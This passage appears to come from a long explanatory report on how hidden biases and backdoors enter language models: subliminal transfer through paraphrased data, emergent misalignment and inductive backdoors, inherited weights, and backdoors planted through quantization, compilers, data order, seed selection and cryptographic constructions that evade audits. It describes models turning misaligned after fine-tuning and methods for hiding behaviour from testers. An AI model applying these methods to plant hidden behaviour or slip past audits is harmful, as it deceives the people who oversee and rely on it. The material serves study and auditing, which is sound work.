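A teacher model can pass on a bias through paraphrases even when they keep the original meaning. Gisler and colleagues had a biased version of GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. Training on these raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. Its preference for two other animals rose by two to three points, and the result for owls could have been chance. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same sentences from a neutral teacher had no clear effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrasing experiment on a Llama model and found that a single direction in the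 model's internal activity accounted for the transfer.

In those tests, the biased model did the rewriting. Rewriting by a clean model should work better, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that neither filtering the data nor having another model paraphrase it reliably stopped a hidden sentiment from passing between model families, though audits of the finished models sometimes caught it. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and AI judges could often spot subtle traces of the sentiment in that data. This looks more like a faint slant in the wording than the owl effect, which would explain why it passes between families so easily.

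Statistical analysis can detect differences that readers overlook. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a classifier that only counted words separated an unsafe agent's cleaned records from a normal agent's without error. But the words that distinguished them concerned format, such as "function" and "tool", and an auditor could not have told from them that anything was unsafe. The comparison also needed matching records from the normal agent, which the buyer of a foreign dataset is unlikely to have.

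Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a method that needs neither a clean teacher nor a guess about the bias. The developer collects datasets on several different tasks from the suspect teacher, and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. The skills that the model learns vary with the task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method estimates the direction of the trait as

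û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree. The developer then exaggerates the model's movement along û and reads what it writes. With animal preferences in a Qwen model, the animal began to turn up in answers on unrelated topics, and removing the direction suppressed the preference at almost no cost to the tasks.

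The calculation always produces some direction, so a person must decide whether it is a bias. The calculation can also miss a trait that the datasets transmit unevenly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for a written instruction that would explain the data. It recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, even from data that affects models other than the teacher. Both methods have succeeded on traits planted by researchers, but a real bias may be less clearly defined.

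### Narrow examples with broad effects

Readable examples can also teach a model something that none of them states. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

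The security-course control suggests that the model learned from what the code implied about its author. On this account, pretraining gives a model patterns for many kinds of author, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious one. The 2026 paper supports this account with evidence that blocking the malicious pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on the insecure code produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

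Later work makes the effect look less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both large ones from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, and model size strongly predicted it. Stopping training earlier usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) responds to such problems with a benchmark that compares each model with one fine-tuned on matched harmless data.

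In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on facts about Hitler gave it a Hitler persona, even though each fact was innocuous on its own. In an inductive backdoor, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the model arrives at both by generalising. One model was trained on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer Terminator's goals. A developer cannot rule this out by reading documents one at a time, because the effect comes from the documents in combination. The developer would have to train a trial model on the whole set and test it.

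### Products built on someone else's model

A company that builds on a foreign open-weight model can inherit a bias without any of these subtle channels, because it starts with the model's weights. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what comes with them: the model's knowledge, its tokeniser, its associations and opinions, any memorised text or backdoors, and the licence. Renaming the product changes none of these. This exposure is growing, since Chinese open-weight models seem to have caught up with or passed their rivals in adoption, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

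Subliminal learning is also most likely when teacher and student start from the same weights, which is what made the owl experiment work. This happens if a company downloads a Qwen checkpoint and trains it on text from another version of the same checkpoint. When Alibaba trains Qwen on the outputs of American models, the starting weights differ, but the American models' opinions and habits may still pass through ordinary wording, or through answers to routine tasks as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

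Political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from it, according to research by Naseh and colleagues (2025) cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek can pass on such restrictions without their users' knowledge. Neither case requires a subliminal signal, since a distilled model can copy refusals that appear openly in its training data.

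Developers can change the behaviour a model inherits. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), outside groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it used to suppress, and others have edited the weights most associated with censorship. Both kinds of variant kept most of the original's ability. These groups knew which topics to look for, but even then the result depends on the method. When Liu and colleagues tried to neutralise models with a known political lean, fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions removed the lean, while preference training on a balanced mixture left most of it in place.

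### What Cisco found about lineage

In August 2026, the network company Cisco and the firm VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry remains detectable after another company has retrained and renamed it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the company built some Nemotron models on Qwen weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own weights. One of them, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, carries NVIDIA's name but descends from a Qwen model that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had trained by distillation from R1.

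Cisco's tool compares the weights of released models, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue (the closest 15 of 184 with Cisco's tool, and the closest 100 of 1,159 with VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (range) |
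|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama weights | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, and chance would rarely produce that order. Google's and Meta's models did not have unusually many Qwen neighbours. But the ranges overlap so much that an investigator could not use this count to determine whether a particular Nemotron model came from Qwen or from NVIDIA's own weights. The NVIDIA-built models also behaved more like Qwen than expected from their weights. Training on Qwen's outputs could explain this, and NVIDIA documents using Qwen to generate training data, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the catalogues and methods as the cause.

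The study detected a family resemblance in the Nemotron models but did not test whether they had inherited any particular bias, backdoor or censorship. When a parent model has a known fault, investigators have reason to test its descendants for it. Cisco notes that an inventory organised by publisher could miss descendants of a model that turns out to be compromised. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that firms rarely record how they alter models after downloading them, so few could trace those descendants from their own files.

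A country label still helps establish who is legally accountable and which government could compel them, but it does not show whose weights or outputs went into the model, who hosts it, who receives its users' data or who can update it. A ban based on the publisher's country could therefore block a Qwen model that runs offline while allowing an American product built on the same weights.

### Inheritance and intent

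Even if a product gives the same answers as DeepSeek and has the same weights, its publisher might have known and said nothing, never tested for bias, or bought the model from a supplier who concealed its origin. The product's answers would be the same in each case.

Intent can also differ between the companies that contribute to a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that China-sensitive topics stand out sharply inside Qwen2.5 but not inside a Llama model, and it concludes that someone installed the behaviour deliberately. That is evidence about Qwen's developer. The same pattern in a model built on Qwen would not be evidence of the motives of the company that built it. With subliminal learning, even the teacher's developer may be unaware of the trait. To establish intent, an investigator would need to know what instructions staff were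 given, why the company chose a particular teacher or dataset, and what test results it saw before release.

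## Can a single engineering choice tilt a model?

Even with clean training data, a developer must choose an architecture, training code, data order and random seed, and later how to compress the finished weights and compile them for a particular chip. Researchers have planted backdoors through most of these choices without adding any bad documents to the data. An auditor can usually find such a backdoor by examining the right stage of the pipeline. A developer who trains several models without tampering and releases the one whose bias suits them best is harder to catch, but the bias gained this way is small.

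### Compressing the weights

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware, such as a laptop or a military handset. Each rounded value stands for a range of original values, so two models that behave differently can become identical after quantization.

To exploit this, an attacker trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published model passes its tests, but the malicious behavior returns when a user compresses it. Egashira and colleagues first demonstrated this on language models in 2024.

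In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) applied the attack to two English-to-Ukrainian translation models, each with just over a billion weights. At full precision, neither model confused friendly and hostile forces in any of the test messages. After 4-bit compression, they swapped 82 and 85 percent of these terms. The researchers also made two small general models shift to the right when summarising political texts. A classifier placed the compressed models' summaries 0.22 to 0.33 further right on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the last training before compression had used left-wing answers, so the experiment does not show that a tilted model can look neutral before it is compressed. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) got compressed models to insert advertisements with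 a 92 percent success rate.

The attacker has to guess how users will compress the model. One translation attack built for 8-bit compression worked on 86 percent of terms, but on only 5 percent under a 4-bit method. The retraining also somewhat reduced the quality of the full-precision models, which a strict buyer might notice. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the exact figures are uncertain. In every case they tried, testing the compressed version that users would run, and not just the original, would have exposed the behaviour.

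### Compilers

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this translation. Its trigger for text was a pattern in the spacing of an ordinary word such as "and". The pattern did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a tester would be very unlikely to produce it by accident. An auditor could inspect the data, architecture and weights and find nothing, because the backdoor does not exist until the model is compiled. To find it, the auditor would have to examine the compiler's source code or the compiled program, and the compiled program is very hard to read.

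A later attack doesn't require tampering with the compiler. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers regroup such sums to save time, which normally changes a model's outputs by less than a millionth. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, built image classifiers that magnify this difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation with each of three compilers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in at least 96 percent of cases. The method also worked on small text classifiers, though the researchers did not try it on a large generative model.

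The model's outputs before and after compilation agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time on ordinary inputs, so comparing the two versions on such inputs would reveal little. An auditor would need to run backdoor detectors on the compiled version, which is difficult because compilation often removes the functions needed to trace how an output depends on the weights. Fine-tuning the model before compiling it cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to between 18 and 24 percent on two ten-way classification tasks, where guessing would give 10 percent.

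Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models with no known tampering. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably changed the model's answer after compilation. They started from images on which the model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, which makes the finding less alarming. Still, an investigator who finds that a model behaves differently after compilation can't assume that someone planned it.

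### Architecture and training code

A model's architecture defines the calculations that use its weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a hidden path to the architecture that reacts to a trigger in an image. They then discarded the weights and retrained the models from scratch on different data. Retraining removed backdoors stored in the weights, but the architectural one survived, and its trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A buyer who retrains a suspect model would therefore keep this backdoor.

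Clifford and colleagues point out that the attack could ruin an answer but could not control which wrong answer the model gave, so in the terms used earlier it is sabotage rather than subversion. An auditor can look for it by comparing the model's calculations with the published design and working out what each extra step does. Most large language models follow a few well-known designs, so an unexplained path ought to stand out. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that this check gets harder when software designs the architecture automatically, because the results can be too complicated for anyone to account for every part.

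Changing the training code gives an attacker more control. Clifford and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor by altering the loss function, the formula that scores a model's predictions during training. They did this without knowing anything about the training data. Another attack altered dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. The attackers chose which parts to switch off, which made the model worse at recognising particular classes. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) ranks changes to the training framework among the most powerful attacks on a model's randomness, but also among the less covert. A reviewer can read the altered lines, provided that the reviewed code is the code that ran. That condition may not hold, because someone has already slipped a malicious component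 into the supply chain of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks.

### The order of the data

Models learn from data in small batches, and each batch changes the weights from which the next one starts. Suppose that a model trains on batch A and then on batch B. The total change in its weights is approximately

−η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

Here η is the size of a training step, g_A and g_B are the directions in which each batch's error rises fastest, and H_B describes how B's direction changes as the weights move. The first part is the same whichever batch comes first, but the second part would become η²H_A g_B if B came first. The second part is small for any one pair of batches, but someone who controls the order can make it add up over thousands of steps.

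Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, 2021) reordered genuine training images by how badly a second model predicted them. An image classifier that would normally reach 91 percent accuracy got no higher than 31 percent. Changing only the order of whole batches did much less damage, and almost none to a model that classified news stories.

The researchers also planted backdoors by filling training batches with genuine images, chosen so that their combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had access to the model during training, the trigger worked on 91 percent of images on average, compared with 99 percent for ordinary poisoned data. Without that access, it worked on 68 percent. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, because every image is real and correctly labelled.

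These were small classifiers that saw the same data many times, so an outsider could use the first pass to learn what the data contained and start the attack on the second. Large language models see much of their pretraining text only once, so an outsider would have less opportunity. A more recent experiment, in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), found a weaker effect, which the paper describes as modest. Choosing which examples came first lowered a model's accuracy for several passes through the data, but the model kept learning.

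The experiment closest to hidden bias is a 2023 study by Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained a small network to predict people's incomes from census data, repeating the training 50 times under each of several conditions, and measured how differently it treated men and women. When they varied the starting weights but kept the data order fixed, the gap barely changed from run to run. When they varied only the data order, the gap varied as much as when they changed both. The most recent batches of data had the most influence, so the researchers could control accuracy for each group by choosing the data order for a single training pass, with little effect on overall accuracy. This worked even when the training included measures against bias.

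To catch a manipulated training data order, an auditor needs a record of which items entered each batch and the seed that supposedly produced that order. Rerunning the shuffling code with that seed should reproduce the recorded order. This takes far less computation than repeating the training, but the record could be false, and confirming it means recomputing at least part of the training run.

### Equally good models that behave differently

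The shuffling check confirms that the order came from the seed, but not why the developer used that seed. The reason matters because many sets of weights score equally well on the training data yet produce different answers to questions that nobody tested. Researchers call this underspecification, and the seed helps determine which of these models a developer ends up with.

Ganesh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, changing only the seed. Measures of bias varied significantly between the copies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work on such copies, which found that changing the pretraining seed affects answers on ordinary tasks less than changing the fine-tuning seed does, but still shifts bias. The seed also affects safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety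 and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, its score on a test of harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Releasing the most tilted run

A developer who wants a particular bias could use this natural variation without tampering with anything. The method is to train several models honestly, measure the bias of each and release the most tilted. Suppose that the bias measure varies between honest runs in a bell curve with standard deviation s. If Φ(x) is the chance that one run lands less than x standard deviations above the average, the chance that all n runs do is

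Φ(x)ⁿ

For 20 runs, this probability is one half at x = 1.82, so the most tilted run has an even chance of exceeding the average by more than 1.82s. The gap between them averages 1.87s. More runs widen the gap, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. The last column of the table uses a measured value of s. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points between seeds on CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences.

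| Honest runs trained | Average shift of the most tilted run | Shift on CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2s | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 1.9s | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 2.5s | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 3.9 points |

The logs of the released run would all be accurate. The data would be clean, the code standard and the data order correct for the seed, and repeating the run would produce the same model. The model itself would not look unusual either, since about 3 percent of honest developers who trained only once would get a model at least 1.9 standard deviations from the average in the same direction. The only evidence of the tampering would be the other 19 runs and the developer's reason for rejecting them.

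Picking the most tilted of many training runs can't shift a model far beyond what honest training produces anyway, and that is usually much less than a change of data can achieve. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets, with three seeds for each. The average bias scores for the two datasets were 0.38 apart, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024. Keeping the most tilted of 100 runs would add about 0.06, a sixth of the effect of switching datasets. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

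Models may vary more between seeds on narrow subjects than on broad ones. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by only 3.94 points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. That category has fewer than a hundred sentence pairs, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in what models predict. Larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, but they agreed less on rare words than on common ones. A developer who cared about one obscure dispute might therefore find more variation to exploit than one who wanted a general political lean.

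Even then, some of the apparent gain would be luck, so the run that looks most tilted on one set of questions will usually look less tilted on the next. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the seeds closest to neutral differed between the two bias tests, and their ranking kept changing during training. The paper concludes that choosing a seed is unlikely to reduce bias reliably. For the same reason, it would not reliably add bias.

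Cost is the other limit. Ganesh and colleagues cite an estimate of about $450,000 to train a model of GPT-3's quality, so 100 runs would cost $45 million. The largest current models cost far more, and 20 full pretraining runs would be hard to hide from whoever pays for the computing. Post-training is much cheaper, and developers ordinarily try several versions and keep one, so a developer who does this has an innocent explanation.

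A developer may not need extra training runs to tilt a model. In the census experiment, the gap between men and women varied so much from one pass through the training data to the next that Ganesh and colleagues recommend using a single run to estimate the variation between runs. Accuracy had already settled by then, so a developer could have picked a checkpoint with a convenient gap without losing accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested how far this works with a large language model. If it does, an auditor should ask why the developer released that checkpoint as well as why it used that seed.

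### When a few numbers weakened a standard

Cryptographers have dealt with suspicious numbers before. Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard method for generating the random numbers from which software makes encryption keys. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which looked like arbitrary constants. Anyone who chose them could also know a secret number d such that P = dQ. If the generator's internal state is u, its output reveals most of uQ, and its next state comes from uP. Since

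d(uQ) = u(dQ) = uP

a person who knows d can go from one output to the next state and predict everything that follows.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, report that the US National Security Agency pushed to have the method included in a standard. Researchers were raising concerns by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its products. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a programme to covertly weaken encryption standards. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) notes that Checkoway and colleagues later showed how to exploit the method in practice against TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

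A product could follow the standard exactly and still be insecure, so checking its compliance would not have helped. It would have been more useful to ask where P and Q had come from. AI training is similar in this respect, because a record that a developer used seed 4071 doesn't help unless we also know how many other seeds the developer tried.

But choosing Q gave the attacker a precise secret with almost no effort. No known formula leads from a seed to a chosen bias in a large language model, so a developer has to train a model from each candidate seed and measure its bias. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that tampered randomness can hide a true backdoor, but only for much simpler kinds of model.

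Research on other cryptographic constants is a closer parallel to picking a training run. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows of a secret weakness that affects one elliptic curve in a million. Standards bodies had tried to rule out manipulation by deriving their curves from natural-looking constants with a published procedure. But there are many such constants and reasonable procedures, so the attacker could try combinations until one gave a weak curve. It is feasible to test a million curves but not to train a million large models, and even the most tilted of a million models would be less than five standard deviations from the average.

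Machine-learning software also handles random numbers less carefully than cryptographic software does. Prabhu and colleagues found no major framework that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators, and one, Keras, starts from the same fixed text by default. Even after Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 produced by a common generator, the output passed the tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. The change distorted a widely used measure of how much interference a classifier can withstand by a factor of up to 81. Because the attack targeted the evaluation, an auditor can avoid it by using a separate, trusted generator.

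### Seeds that nobody chose

Public randomness can remove the developer's choice of seed. The developer first fixes the data, code and settings and publishes a hash of them. The seed then comes from a number nobody could have known at that point, such as a later value from a public randomness beacon, which releases random numbers on a schedule. Anyone can confirm that the seed matches that number.

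The order of these steps matters because a developer who sees the number first can still try different settings until one produces a convenient model. The developer must also register every run in advance, including those it later abandons, or it could discard an unwanted result and wait for the next number. Large runs often crash or become unstable, and restarting one from an earlier checkpoint with a different data order gives the developer another chance to choose. The rules would have to cover restarts and state in advance how the developer will pick the checkpoint to release.

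*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists other ways to secure the randomness. The customer can supply it, the developer can prove that it generated the numbers properly, or several servers can produce them jointly, provided at least one is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that these methods suit a customer who specifies the training procedure and only rents the computing power. A customer who relies on the developer's expertise also leaves the architecture, data and settings to the developer, and a random seed does not constrain those choices.

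## Can tampering be mathematically impossible to detect?

Tampering can be mathematically impossible to detect for some models and some kinds of access, though cryptographers' proofs of this mostly assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The proofs concern backdoors and do not show that a hidden bias in ordinary answers would be undetectable. They also require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training, which is much more than a data supplier usually controls.

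### Hard problems and digital signatures

A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but cryptographers assume that nobody can recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. They call a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse a one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though nearly all of cryptography depends on their existence.

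A problem is "hard," in the technical sense used here, if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of solving it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition of hardness describes what happens as problems grow, so it does not show how large a particular model must be for its backdoor to be safe from discovery.

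A digital signature uses a hard problem to show who approved a message. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. The signer uses the secret key to turn any message into a signature, a string of bits, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the secret key, nobody should be able to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. A phone can use this to check that a software update came from its manufacturer.

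### A loan classifier with a hidden approval code

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers how to alter minor details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier always approves them. The bank will test the classifier on past applications, so the classifier must behave normally on those.

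In a simple version of the attack, the firm divides the bits of an application into 128 groups and secretly decides, for each group, whether the number of ones should be odd or even. If all 128 groups match this pattern, the classifier approves the loan. The firm can make any application match by changing at most one bit per group. The bank would have to match the pattern by luck, with a chance of one in 2¹²⁸ on each attempt. Even if it tested a billion applications a second for the age of the universe, it would have only about one chance in a trillion of triggering the backdoor.

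This version has two weaknesses. The pattern is part of the classifier, so anyone who inspects the classifier can read it. Someone who collects enough altered applications can also work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature. They treat each application as three parts: the main content w, a bit y for the decision the customer wants, and some minor bits s. If f is the original classifier, the tampered one is

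f′(w, y, s) = y if s is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, s) otherwise

Only the firm has the secret key, so only the firm can write a valid s.

Suppose the bank could efficiently find, by sending queries, an application on which f and f′ disagree. They can disagree only when s is a valid signature, so the bank would have forged a signature without the secret key. So if forging signatures is hard, finding the backdoor by queries is hard too. The argument works for any classifier with enough room in its input for a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function.

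The argument still holds if the bank can read the weights, since they contain only the public key. The bank could not set off the backdoor, but it might see that one was there. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), someone who inspects the weights can easily find the part that checks signatures. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built this kind of backdoor into image classifiers and found that it worked, but that checking signatures added a lot of computation.

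Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can protect any network from fine-tuning by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote. A small change to one weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it affects the output, so here it would leave every weight unchanged. But a buyer would probably notice that fine-tuning did nothing, and anyone who looked at the weights would find three identical networks.

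The proof also implies a limit on what the attacker can do. If no efficient test can distinguish the tampered classifier from the original, the two must give the same output on almost every ordinary input. Comparing them would reveal a consistent bias against applicants from one district, so this method cannot hide such a bias. A slight bias can still escape notice in other ways, but the cryptography does not make it harder to detect.

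### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

White-box undetectability is a stronger property. It means that no efficient test can tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one even when the auditor has every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for a method called random Fourier features, which produces classifiers of the form

f(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

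The developer chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the decision.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. The attacker then trains the wᵢ honestly on the correct data. Adding k to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

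cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

When every term changes sign, the sum also changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval. This works as long as the original decision was not too close to the borderline.

The tampered gᵢ look almost exactly like honest ones. Along the secret direction, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, a pattern cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction, they follow an ordinary bell curve. An auditor who knew the secret direction would see the layers at once, but there are far too many directions to search.

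To prove that no cleverer method exists, Goldwasser and colleagues show how a backdoor detector could solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Someone could use a batch of vectors as the gᵢ, train a classifier on top and run the detector to learn whether the vectors came from a bell curve or from pancakes. Earlier work had shown that telling these apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

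The result holds even if the auditor also has the training data and the random numbers the attacker used, so most of what process access provides would not help either. The auditor would have to secure the source of the random numbers.

The theorem covers a narrow class of models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features and sketch a similar result for another network with one hidden layer. The second result relies on a different assumption, called planted clique, that no efficient algorithm can find a modest group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph. In both cases the first layer is random and is left untrained. Developers of language models also start from random weights, but then train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that training.

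Even within its class, the backdoor has drawbacks for the attacker. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. Most classifiers have natural weak points, where a small change to the input flips the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key requires a much smaller change than these weak points do. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently flip the answer with an even smaller change than the key's owner needs. If so, the backdoor is impossible to detect but gives the attacker no special power.

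*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the attack with two standard Python libraries, so it does not need specialist tools. With the first settings tested, the key changed 87 percent of the classifier's answers, and with stricter ones it changed 99.9 percent. A wrong key changed about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

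Those tests are weak evidence that the tampering is undetectable. The inputs had at most 128 values, and the team caution that they have not shown the hidden problem to be hard at that size. The proof is meant to rule out detection by any efficient test, and these were only six simple ones. Collins and colleagues also point out that the attacker adds the same key every time, so an investigator with a log of past inputs might spot the repeated change even if the model itself looks normal.

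### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction of their own for deeper networks. The first layer must still be random and untrained, and it must compress n input values into a much smaller number, m. Later layers can be trained, as long as they do not stretch or shrink differences too much. The attacker picks a secret list z of plus and minus ones and draws the first layer A so that Az is almost zero. Then

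A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. The attacker can therefore make two different inputs look alike, for instance to create a false match or avoid a true one.

Even unlimited computing power would barely help detect this tampering, so it is undetectable in a stronger sense than the earlier constructions. The best possible test beats guessing by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues need a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody else can find such pairs of inputs.

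In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from networks that people use in practice, including a vision transformer, a common type of image model. They add a faint signal to the weights of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time. The classifiers lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy.

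Their proof shows that finding the signal is as hard as sparse PCA, a statistical problem related to planted clique. But it compares the tampered model with a clean copy that has the same kind of noise in its weights. Developers don't normally add such noise, so an auditor might reasonably ask why it was there, but still could not show that it concealed a backdoor.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

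None of these white-box results covers a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) does, but it assumes that developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets.

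The method relies on a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The attacker converts the network into a logical circuit, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back into a network.

The backdoor works like a password check. The attacker picks a secret password of λ bits and expands it to 2λ bits with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short string into a longer one that looks random. The model stores only the expanded version. It expands a hidden part of each input in the same way, and if the result matches the stored version, it switches to a malicious model.

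The proof has two steps:

1. Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient test can notice the change, because the generator's output looks random.
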